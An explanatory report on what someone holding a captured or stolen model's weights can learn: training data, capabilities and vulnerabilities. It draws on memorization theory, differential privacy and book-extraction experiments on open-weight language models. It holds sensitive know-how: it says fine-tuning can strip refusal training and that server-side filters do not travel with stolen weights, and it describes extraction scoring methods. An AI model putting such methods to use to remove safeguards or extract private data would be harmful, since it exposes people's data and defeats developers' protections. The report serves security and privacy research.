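# What an Adversary Can Learn from a Captured Model's Weights

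## What a captured model is and what comes with it

A model is captured when its weights, the numbers it learned in training, reach someone the developer did not intend to have them. That person may have seized the equipment, stolen the file or taken a product apart. Many AI models now run on equipment their developers do not control, such as a phone that sorts photographs or a drone that stays on target after its radio link fails. Models on a company's own servers are safer, though thieves can break into those too. Someone who has the weights can try to find out what data went into the model, what it can do and where it fails. How much they learn depends first on what weights are and on what other files came with them.

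### Weights

Nearly all the models at issue are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units joined by connections. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, and adds up the products. The unit's output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, the w's are the connection strengths, b is another learned number called the bias, and f is a fixed function. All the w's and b's in the network are together called its weights, or parameters. In an image model, the first layers may respond to edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into objects such as faces, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. California's SB 53 (2025), a law on the developers of the largest models, similarly defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that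 training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs.

The weights start out as arbitrary numbers. Training software feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one and computes an error, L. For each weight, it then calculates the gradient, ∂L/∂w, which measures how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The software shifts each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step, and repeats the process with more examples. Nobody writes a rule into the network that tanks have tracks, and no line of the finished file contains one. The effect of each example is spread across many weights, which also carry the effects of many other examples. The file is therefore not organized like a database, and experiments are needed to find out whether anyone can recover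 individual examples from it.

The first stage of training a large general-purpose model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of data, such as a collection of X-ray images. Both stages change the same weights, so if an army fine-tunes a public model on its own reconnaissance pictures, the resulting weights reflect both the public data and the secret data.

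When training ends, the developer saves the weights. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper by Marcus Comiter from Harvard's Belfer Center, calls the result "just a digital file". People can copy or steal it like any other file. A model with a billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory card. To run the copy, its holder needs a suitable processor and the architecture, meaning the layout of the layers and connections. The copy then computes what the original would. Training is the expensive part, so whoever obtains the file gets most of what the developer paid for.

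### Companion files

A file of weights does little by itself, so developers combine it with other software to make a working product. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. A model on a phone or a drone has fewer additions. The files stored with it, called companion files, may include the code that prepares camera images for the model, a list of class labels, written instructions (prompts), reference images and logs of past use.

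Companion files and weights reveal different things and take different kinds of work to read. For example, a model that detects vehicles may output only "class 7, 91 percent" for a picture. The label file records that class 7 means a fuel truck, so the holder can learn in a minute what the builders wanted the model to find. Without the file, the holder would have to show the model many pictures to work out what sets off class 7. The label file doesn't show whether the model finds fuel trucks reliably, at night or from above, and it may list classes the builders never cared about, left over from a public model. The holder has to run the model to learn how it responds to a picture, because that depends on the weights.

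The distinction between weights and companion files matters when judging reports of captured equipment. After a Russian drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, Ukrainian experts found terrain images and code indicating its target types on its unencrypted computer, according to Meduza's (2026) account of a New York Times investigation. The images and code were companion files, so the finding doesn't establish what the weights alone would have disclosed.

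*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line for outside audits of AI companies. It separates access to the model's inner workings from "outside-the-box" access, which covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and findings from the developer's own tests. A captured device contains only the outside-the-box material that the product needs to run. Training data normally stays with the developer. Even an auditor allowed to see the weights and source code typically does not see the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes.

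### Four routes to an outsider

The first route is seizing equipment. Comiter expected armies to lose AI-equipped weapons routinely in future conflicts. The model has to be stored on the weapon because an enemy can jam radio links and battlefield networks lack the bandwidth to send everything to a distant data center. Whoever recovers the weapon therefore gets the weights and the companion files together, though crash damage or encryption may limit what they can read.

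Buying a device that contains a model attracts less attention than seizing one in combat. In Comiter's example, someone could buy a self-driving car to get at the model on its on-board computer and use it to prepare attacks on other cars of the same kind. The developer intended the buyer to use the model without having its weights. Compared with a soldier searching wreckage, the buyer has an intact device, plenty of time and the option of buying another.

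A thief who steals a model from a server gets the files but not the equipment, and may also get material that was never in any product, such as the training data. The owner may not notice, because an intruder can look around without necessarily setting off an alarm. In a study of weight theft, RAND (2024) identified at least one leak, and perhaps two, of models that were among the strongest of their day. It said a thief would also need computing power and the model's architecture, which it might be possible to work out from the weights.

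Publication differs from the other cases because the developer of an open-weight model chooses to offer the weights for download, so nobody has captured them. But an outsider who downloads them is in almost the same position as someone who captured them. As *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out, anyone can copy and redistribute published weights indefinitely, and the developer cannot recall them.

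### Query access and full access

Most people who use a powerful model have only query access, meaning they send inputs over the internet and read the outputs. Someone who holds the weights has full access. Auditors call these black-box and white-box access, and use "grey-box" for the stages in between, where an outsider sees some internal values. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades access for outside testers on this scale.

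A company that serves a model can log every query, cap the number of queries and cut off a suspicious customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that legitimate testers face very low rate limits, updates in the middle of a test that invalidate earlier results, and providers who swap in weaker models under heavy load without notice. Comiter wanted operators to watch for probing but conceded that it is hard to recognize, since a user who sends the same image to a content filter a hundred times may be a diligent programmer or an attacker. Someone who holds a captured model faces none of these obstacles. Their copy does not change from one day to the next, they can run it as often as their hardware allows, and no one else logs their queries.

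Even unlimited queries give an incomplete picture of a model. Casper and colleagues argue that there are so many possible inputs that testers have to rely on hunches about which ones matter. Someone with full access can also observe the computation itself. They can read the activations, which are the values each unit produces on the way to an answer. They can also compute gradients, which are used in training, to see how a small change in the input would move the output. Someone with only query access has to try the change and see what happens. Casper and colleagues set out which testing techniques each level of access permits, and query access is not enough for attacks that use gradients or for most study of a model's internal mechanisms. For some purposes the difference is one of degree. Comiter judged deceptive inputs relatively easy to craft with the model in hand, and harder but still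 practical without it.

The holder can also change the model. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that do not appear in ordinary use, which is one reason Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to do it. It can also undo training that taught a model to refuse certain requests. Filters that ran alongside the model on the company's server do not run on the holder's machine. Some audit schemes let an outsider run any computation on a model, including fine-tuning, without being able to copy the weights. The developer can end that access at any time, but has no such control over a captured copy.

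Someone with full access to a model can see every weight without understanding what any of them does. The model may also behave differently outside its original product, for instance if the holder does not know how the product's code scaled camera images. Testing the finished product avoids this second problem because it measures the behavior users encounter.

### Three questions for the holder

Someone with this access has three kinds of goal, one of which is to learn about the training data. A model may have memorized some of its training examples, meaning that its weights encode those specific items, and extraction means trying to make the model reproduce them. Membership inference is more modest and means trying to determine only whether a given record was in the training set. Even general facts about a military model's training data, such as which vehicles appeared in the pictures or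 what kind of sensor took them, would be useful to an enemy.

An adversary can also learn the model's capabilities, meaning what it can recognize or do, including abilities that its developer tried to suppress or never discovered. Finally, the adversary can learn the model's vulnerabilities, such as its weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misreads them. Comiter's paper gives the example of a stop sign that a self-driving car mistakes for a green light after someone adds a few strips of tape.

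Succeeding at one of these does not mean succeeding at the others. For example, someone with a captured detector might find a paint pattern that hides a truck from it but learn nothing about the photographs used to train it.

### Open-weight models as stand-ins

People who capture models have good reasons to keep their findings secret, so most of the public evidence comes from open-weight models. A researcher who downloads a model can do anything with it that a thief could, and if the developer has also released the training data, the researcher can check whether an example that seems to have been recovered from the model was in that data. Open-weight models are also not far behind the best models. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put their lag behind leading closed models at less than one year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety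 Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at several months.

Experiments on published models may understate what a stolen one contains. A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can remove private records or dangerous material from the data before training. The 2025 update cites evidence that filtering out harmful topics at this stage prevents misuse of open-weight models more robustly. A developer who expects the weights to stay secret has less reason to filter the data.

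The other difference is in size and purpose. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes drones using models for narrow jobs such as identifying images, avoiding collisions and locking onto a target. These models must also run on small hardware. One Russian drone, according to TechSpot, uses an Nvidia computer that costs $249 and fits in a palm. Even the ten most downloaded open-weight text generators vary in size by a factor of about 400, according to *Beyond the Binary*, and a drone's detector is a different kind of model from all of them because it outputs labels and positions instead of text. A language model can reproduce a passage from its training data, but a detector has no such direct way to output a training photograph, whatever its weights retain, so results for one kind of model need separate confirmation for the other.

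### Comiter's warning about shared data

In an early statement of the whole problem, Comiter noted that models were moving out of data centers and onto weapons and consumer products, where an adversary could get hold of them. Comiter argued that the military should treat a captured AI system like a downed drone, as sensitive technology that the enemy will now study. The paper bases this case on laboratory work with adversarial examples and on the drone analogy, and reports no experiments on captured equipment.

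Military datasets are expensive to collect and label, so the services have a strong incentive to share them. Comiter warned that the loss of one system could therefore expose every other system that depends on the same data. He proposed mapping in advance which systems share which datasets, so that operators know at once what to replace or retrain.

This warning combines a well-supported claim with a weaker one. The stronger claim is that an input that fools the captured model will often fool related models too. Comiter had research behind this, since attacks built on a "copy model" trained on the same or similar data tend to work on the original. The weaker claim is that the holder could recover the shared data from the weights, which the paper's evidence does not support. Capture also adds little in some cases. Comiter's example is a system that recognizes an enemy's aircraft by radar.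 The enemy owns the aircraft, so it can record their signatures, train its own copy of the model and look for weaknesses without capturing anything.

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have since begun sharing combat data with developers. Russia's defense ministry has built a service that gives drone developers access to data on the combat use of drones, Militarnyi reports. Ukraine is opening 5 million frames of combat footage to as many as 12 British defense companies, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026). The companies must train their models inside a protected system that the footage never leaves. If they are to put the models on weapons, the weights will presumably have to leave that system, along with whatever they retain of the footage.

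## Theory: how much training data the weights can hold

The size of a weights file limits how much training data anyone could recover from it. A file of n bits can take only 2ⁿ different forms. If there are more possible training sets than that, some of them must produce identical files, and no one can tell from such a file which set the developer used, whatever their methods or computing power. But the limit applies only to the total amount of data, so the file may still contain exact copies of some training items.

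### The size limit in two examples

A language model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 GB. Meta's Llama 3 family includes a model of this size, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the family's training data as about 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. At roughly four bytes a token, that is about 60 TB of text, more than 400 times the size of the weights. If the weights held only uncompressed copies of the training text, they could hold about 0.2 percent of it.

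Compressing the training data raises that share, because ordinary text can be stored in fewer bytes without losing information. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) puts 15 trillion tokens at about 7 TB. That is less than four bits a token, which fits heavily compressed text better than plain text. At that size, the file could hold at most 2 percent of the data.

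The second example is a 10 MB object detector, small enough for a phone or a cheap drone. An uncompressed color image of 640 by 640 pixels takes three bytes per pixel, or 1.2 MB, so the file is the size of about eight such images. If each image were compressed to a tenth of its size, about eighty would fit. If the developer had trained the detector on 5 million frames, the number that Ukraine is opening to British companies, the file would have two bytes per frame, enough for a class label but far too little for a picture.

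A working model cannot use all of its weights' capacity to store copies of training data, because it also needs some of that capacity to perform its tasks. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the capacity stores particular examples.

### Measuring capacity

A model can produce a training example without having stored it. Morris and colleagues describe a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that has learned arithmetic could give the same answer without having seen that text. The researchers therefore wanted to separate memorization, which is information about the particular dataset, from generalization, which is knowledge of the process that produces such data.

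They did this by treating the model as a compression tool. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the better it predicts a text, the fewer bits someone needs to encode the text with the model's help. The encoding takes about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole text x. The researchers compared the trained model with a reference model that stood for general knowledge of the language. Their estimate of the memorized information amounts to

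memorized bits = log₂ [p_trained(x) / p_reference(x)],

or zero if the reference model predicts the text better. For ordinary text, the reference was a larger model of the same family that had learned from much more data.

The team measured the most that a model can store by training models on random data. They generated strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict one better than chance only by storing some of it. The researchers trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights on larger and larger sets of strings. The total stored rose with the amount of data until it leveled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of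 the extra bits added no storage.

At 3.6 bits per weight, the 70-billion-weight model could memorize 252 billion bits, or 31.5 GB. That is about 0.05 percent of the 60 TB of text, or one bit for every 60 tokens. The experiments involved no image models, but if the figure carried over to a 10 MB detector with 16-bit weights, the detector could memorize about 2.25 MB, less than two uncompressed images.

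The 31.5 GB figure depends on capacity continuing to grow in proportion to size, up to a model 3,500 times larger than the largest in the random-string experiments. Morris and colleagues have some evidence for this from models with up to 1.5 billion weights, whose membership-inference scores roughly matched predictions based on the capacity figure. The estimate also depends on the developer training the model long enough to fill its capacity. The small models were trained on the same strings repeatedly, whereas a large model may be trained on most of its text only once or a few times. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact and only 1 bit after 100.

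Other measurements give lower numbers. Basareh and colleagues trained very small models on up to 49,920 random facts and measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight on the larger sets. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 to 0.83 for another family of small models. At these rates, the 70-billion-weight model would hold about 7 to 19 GB. The true capacity could also be higher, because training rarely finds the best possible weights, so all these experiments measure what models did store, which may be less than they could. Basareh and colleagues think large language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates suggest, because the main body of their models grew slowly as they added facts. But their count for the main body excludes the table that represents each token, which made up 99 percent of the weights in their largest test.

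Real text, unlike random strings, also has patterns a model can learn. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, memorization rose with the amount of training data until the model reached capacity, then fell as general patterns displaced specific examples. A model trained on 60 TB of text is far past that point, so it probably retains less than 31.5 GB of information about particular documents.

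### Why a low average allows complete copies

The model doesn't spread its storage evenly across the training data, so an average of one bit for every 60 tokens can still be useful to an adversary. A novel is about half a megabyte of plain text, roughly one part in 60,000 of the estimated 31.5 GB. The estimate therefore leaves ample room for the first Harry Potter book, which one 70-billion-weight model memorized almost whole.

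Repetition is one cause of the unevenness. If a passage appears a thousand times in the training data, training adjusts the weights in its favor a thousand times, and storing it once reduces the error every time it appears. Famous books, software licenses and standard legal wording all recur this way.

Rare examples can also take up a large share. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from a set of mostly English text and trained a 20-million-weight model on more of it than the model could hold. The documents with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. Seventeen of the twenty most memorized contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, and the model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token.

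Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) offers an explanation for this. Real data contains a few common kinds of case and a great many rare ones, so in a collection of n pictures, many kinds appear exactly once. Some of these are uncommon but real, with a frequency of about 1 in n, and will probably come up again when the model is used. Others are outliers or labeling errors that will never recur. A training program cannot tell the two apart from a single picture, and ignoring all one-off examples would lose the useful ones, so the most accurate approach is to memorize them all, including the errors.

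Feldman turned this into a theorem, in which

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong).

The quantity τ₁ depends only on the size of the dataset and how common the different kinds are. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds, where the nth most common kind is 1/n as frequent as the most common. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones of their kind in the dataset. A model that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate, which is about 15 percent when there are ten classes.

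Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. They trained 2,000 models, each on a random 70 percent of the images. For each image, they compared how often models labeled it correctly with and without it in their training set. For about 32 percent of the images, the difference was at least 30 percentage points. Removing all of these images from the training set lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is modest but fits the theory. For each of 1,298 test photographs, including or leaving out a single training image markedly changed how often models classified it correctly, which supports the theory more directly.

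This work is of limited use to someone holding a captured detector because it concerns labels. A detector may have memorized that one odd-looking vehicle is a missile launcher while retaining very little of the photograph. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, went beyond labels and described prediction problems in which every sufficiently accurate model must encode nearly all the information in many of its examples, including details irrelevant to the task. They designed these problems to show this effect, but the problems are simple variants of common tasks such as predicting the next symbol.

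More data can reduce the need to memorize. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied how many bits an accurate model must retain about its examples beyond what the examples reveal about their category. In one simple problem, with n examples of d numbers each, the model must retain about d/n bits, so ten times as many examples cut the requirement to a tenth. In another problem, the requirement falls much faster as examples are added. If real detectors follow the same pattern, the vehicles an army has photographed least will leave the most detailed traces in the weights.

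### Differential privacy

A developer can put a mathematical limit on these traces during training. Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing any one record makes little difference to which model comes out. A training method M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

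The probabilities come from randomness in the training. Epsilon (ε) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0 the record has no effect, at ε = 0.1 it can raise the probability by about 11 percent, and at ε = 2 it can multiply the probability by up to 7.4. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases outside that bound. In the usual method, the training software limits how much each example can change the weights and adds random noise to the combined change before each update. Because the guarantee covers the finished weights, it holds whatever someone with full access later does with them.

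Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) show in *Memorization Is Not Extraction* that, under this guarantee, an adversary's chance of recovering a secret from one record is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without that record, plus δ. If the secret is a random six-digit code and the adversary has one guess, the chance without the record is one in a million, and at ε = 2 the model can raise it to at most about 7.4 in a million. With only ten possible answers, the same formula would allow a success rate of up to 74 percent. Repetition also weakens the protection. For a record that appears five times, the simple form of the bound uses 5ε in place of ε, which raises the factor from 7.4 to about 22,000.

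The most prominent test of the method on a language model is VaultGemma, a billion-weight model that Google released in September 2025. It was then the largest open-weight model whose entire training had this guarantee. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, about the length of a short article. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. The sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records under the guarantee.

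*VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to supply it. Similarly, a detector whose guarantee covered single frames would hide what is peculiar to one frame but could still reveal what hundreds of frames share, such as the type of camera or the terrain around one airfield.

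Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data and detected no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model showed some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, then tested passages that appear at least five times in a large public text collection. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 percent of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which is about twice the size, reproduced 10.9 percent, and Llama 3.2 1B, which is VaultGemma's size, reproduced 10.7 percent. Neither was trained with differential privacy. These results are consistent with Google's privacy guarantee, which never covered all the copies of a repeated text together. Diwan and colleagues also could not check whether their passages were in VaultGemma's training data.

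The guarantee reduced quality considerably, as a comparison with the non-private Gemma 3 1B and the much older GPT-2 shows. The two benchmark scores below come from Google's report. The share of correct claims comes from Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, who had each model write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

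| Test (percent correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in generated science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google describes VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. It did no better than GPT-2 on the science articles, although the Wikipedia pages appeared after GPT-2's training ended and were probably in VaultGemma's data.

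Private training most impairs the learning of rare information, as Feldman's argument implies. Ramesh and colleagues taught invented facts to an ordinary GPT-2 model, which without privacy could learn a fact that appeared once in each pass through the data. With private training at ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. These thresholds come from a small experiment and probably don't carry over to VaultGemma, which averaged over about 518,000 sequences at each update to dilute the noise. Poorer learning of rare information is still a problem for a military developer, who may have only a few pictures of the vehicle that matters most.

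A developer can also apply differential privacy only during fine-tuning. Google warns in its report that this leaves the original training data exposed. That matters less to an army that starts from a public model, because it uses its secret pictures only for fine-tuning.

### From stored to recoverable

These results do not show which training items a given model holds. The capacity estimates give a total for the whole file, and Feldman's theorem gives an average over many possible datasets. A privacy guarantee only sets an upper limit on how much a model retains of any one item, so a model with a weak guarantee, or none, may still retain nothing of a particular photograph.

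Che and colleagues proved that a model can memorize a text that no adversary can extract, and that a text can be fully extractable while the usual memorization tests detect nothing. Those tests measure how well the model predicts the text, not whether some input makes the model produce it. The proofs rely on models designed to show this gap, but *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that memorization and membership-inference scores also did not reliably predict which individual examples became extractable in fine-tuned models. The only way to find out whether a text can be extracted is to attempt extraction on real models, and if one method fails, another might still work.

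## Extraction experiments: text recovered from open-weight models

Extraction experiments on language models go back at least to 2021, when Carlini and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose weights anyone could download. They gave the model no prompt, and some of its output matched its training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes the matches as licenses, computer code and other text that occurred many times in that data. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025), citing the GPT-2 work, says phone numbers and email addresses can also be extracted.

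Most later studies drew passages at random from a model's training data and found that the model could complete only a small percentage of them. But someone who captures a model usually wants a particular document, and a model with a low average completion rate can still reproduce some documents in full.

### Scoring a single passage

In the usual test, a researcher gives the model the first part of a passage from its training data (the prefix) and checks whether it continues with the exact second part (the suffix). The simplest version uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so each passage gets a yes or no. Products normally pick each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same prefix can lead to many different continuations.

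Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated how often a model would produce the exact suffix. For a suffix of 50 tokens, s₁ to s₅₀, the probability is

p = Pr(s₁ | prefix) × Pr(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × Pr(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁, …, s₄₉).

Each factor is the model's probability for the correct next token, given the preceding text. The product shrinks quickly. A model that gave every correct token a 90 percent chance would produce the whole suffix only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5 percent of the time, and a 100-token suffix only 0.0027 percent of the time. Cooper and colleagues counted a suffix as extracted if p was at least 0.1 percent, or one success in a thousand attempts. That still requires an average of about 87 percent per token, which models almost never reach on text they have not memorized. Because the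 researchers had the weights, they could compute all the probabilities in one pass instead of generating text a thousand times.

To cover a whole book, the team moved a 100-token window (a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix) forward ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby*, with about 270,000 characters, gave roughly 27,000 overlapping windows. The team then computed the book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix.

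### Two hundred books

The team applied the test to 14 open-weight models and 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training. It drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Even for Llama 3.1 70B, which had the highest coverage overall, coverage was under 2 percent for most books. It was much higher for the exceptions, as two of the 200 books illustrate. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors in the lawsuit.

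| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, p ≥ 1% | Same book, p ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p ≥ 1% | Same book, p ≥ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Each figure is the share of the book that falls within suffixes the model would produce at least that often. Extraction from Llama 3.1 70B succeeded only about 0.6 percent of the time on passages drawn at random from Books3, yet the model had memorized practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A low average rate can therefore hide near-complete memorization of a particular book.

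The researchers also checked whether a capable model might produce such passages without having memorized them. They ran the Llama models on four books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, which appear in many other places, nothing came near the threshold. On one of these novels, the highest probability among about 62,000 windows was thirteen orders of magnitude below 0.1 percent. They also ran Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, on a Books3 title. It reproduced only famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

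Every window begins with 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not show that a model can produce a book from start to finish. Cooper and colleagues tested this separately with Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. They supplied the first few words of the opening line and let the model continue from its own output. After they had tried a handful of settings, it produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, scoring 0.992 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Most of the differences were in formatting, though the model sometimes skipped a single-line paragraph. The researchers call this an extreme case that is not representative of the other books they tested.

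### What raises the risk

Repetition in the training data strongly affects extraction, as the theory predicts. Barmina and colleagues could measure this directly because they used models whose training data is fully public. They built a searchable index of that data and counted how often each test passage occurred in it. For each model, they took 1,000 training documents, supplied the first 50 tokens of each, generated ten continuations and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the document's.

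For Comma, a model with 7 billion weights, 0.9 percent of the continuations matched when the passage occurred once in the training data, and 48.5 percent matched when it occurred ten times or more. The second figure is imprecise because it comes from only 26 documents, though those documents produced more than half of all the matches in the test. Repetition mattered much less in OLMo 3, a model with 32 billion weights from another developer, where the rate rose from 0.2 percent for passages that occurred once to 2.8 percent for those that occurred ten times or more. Repeated passages matched more often in both models, but the number of copies of a document can't be used to calculate its risk in an untested model.

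Outsiders rarely know how often a text occurs in a model's training data, so Ma and colleagues used popularity as a substitute. For 32 books from Project Gutenberg, they compared the number of Goodreads ratings with how closely a version of Llama 3.1 70B reproduced the text. The correlation was 0.5, so popularity accounts for about a quarter of the variation. The model came closest on *The Communist Manifesto*, *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and *Romeo and Juliet*. It reproduced five books added to Project Gutenberg after its training cutoff poorly, whatever their popularity. Ratings are an imperfect guide. The base model reproduced *The First Book of Adam and Eve* well although the book had only 344 ratings, perhaps because a religious text can have many copies online and few reviewers.

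Larger models generally memorize more, but developers' choices also matter a lot. Cooper and colleagues found coverage of about 49 percent for *The Alchemist* in Llama 3.1 70B, against 4 percent in DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model and 6 percent in Alibaba's 72-billion-weight model. Among Meta's models of similar size, newer versions typically memorized more of a given book than older ones. Published tests of one model are therefore weak evidence about a different captured model of the same size.

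Coverage also depends on how much text the tester supplies. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage rose from about 12.5 percent with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80 percent with 800-token prefixes, so a test with short prefixes can miss most of what a model has memorized. Longer prefixes brought diminishing returns, however, and the team could not extract some parts of most books at any prefix length it tried.

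### What counts as extraction

A model that outputs a training passage has not necessarily memorized it. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Morris and colleagues make a similar point with an arithmetic example and conclude that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that extraction is good evidence as long as researchers run the same test on comparable text that the model never saw. The unseen text shows how often the model succeeds through general predictive ability, and the model must do better than that on a training passage for extraction to be evidence of memorization.

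Their test works as follows. The researchers score N unseen passages from the same kind of source as the passage they want to judge. They then compute

p-value = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1).

A small value means that almost no unseen passage did as well. The researchers choose in advance the false-alarm rate they will accept, say one in a thousand, and claim memorization only if the value is no higher than that rate. With 5,000 unseen passages, the smallest possible value is 1 in 5,001, so a threshold below that would require more passages.

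They applied this to OLMo 2 32B, another model with public training data, using Wikipedia articles from before and after its training cutoff. With 10-token suffixes, the model exactly completed 7.54 percent of the passages it had trained on. The false-alarm rate, measured on articles it had not trained on, was 1.84 percent, so about 24 percent of the apparent extractions could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token suffixes, the extraction rate was 0.74 percent and the false-alarm rate was 0.04 percent. The only false alarm at that length was a passage that turned out to match text in the training data.

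The 50-token suffixes had a lower raw success rate but gave stronger evidence. When the researchers used probabilities instead of a yes-or-no match and held false alarms to about 0.1 percent, they could attribute 2.64 percent of the 50-token suffixes to memorization, compared with 1.06 percent of the 10-token ones. This supports the field's usual practice of requiring at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, to claim extraction.

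The same comparison can reveal memorization that the earlier book study missed. The 2026 team paired four books from Llama's training data with later books by the same authors and used the best-scoring passage in each later book as the threshold. They first had to remove quotations from the later books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which they paired with *The Hunger Games*, quotes Poe's "The Raven," which was probably in the training data. The thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the 10⁻³ that the 2025 study required. By the new standard, the model had memorized 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but effectively none of *Killer Instinct*.

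Much of this text is of no practical use to an adversary. If a suffix has a probability of 10⁻²¹, someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95 percent sure of seeing it. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and that someone could also obtain in a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, only 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies. This figure assumes random sampling, and the researchers note that other ways of generating text can sometimes produce improbable passages with much less computation.

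Exact matching also leaves out copies with small differences. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted a suffix as extracted if the model produced a version within five edits of it, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. On 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, the measured rate depended heavily on the definition:

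| What counts as a success | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| The most probable continuation matches exactly | 0.61% |
| The exact suffix has a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% |
| The most probable continuation is within five edits | 1.62% |
| All versions found within five edits have a combined probability of at least 0.1% | 2.57% |

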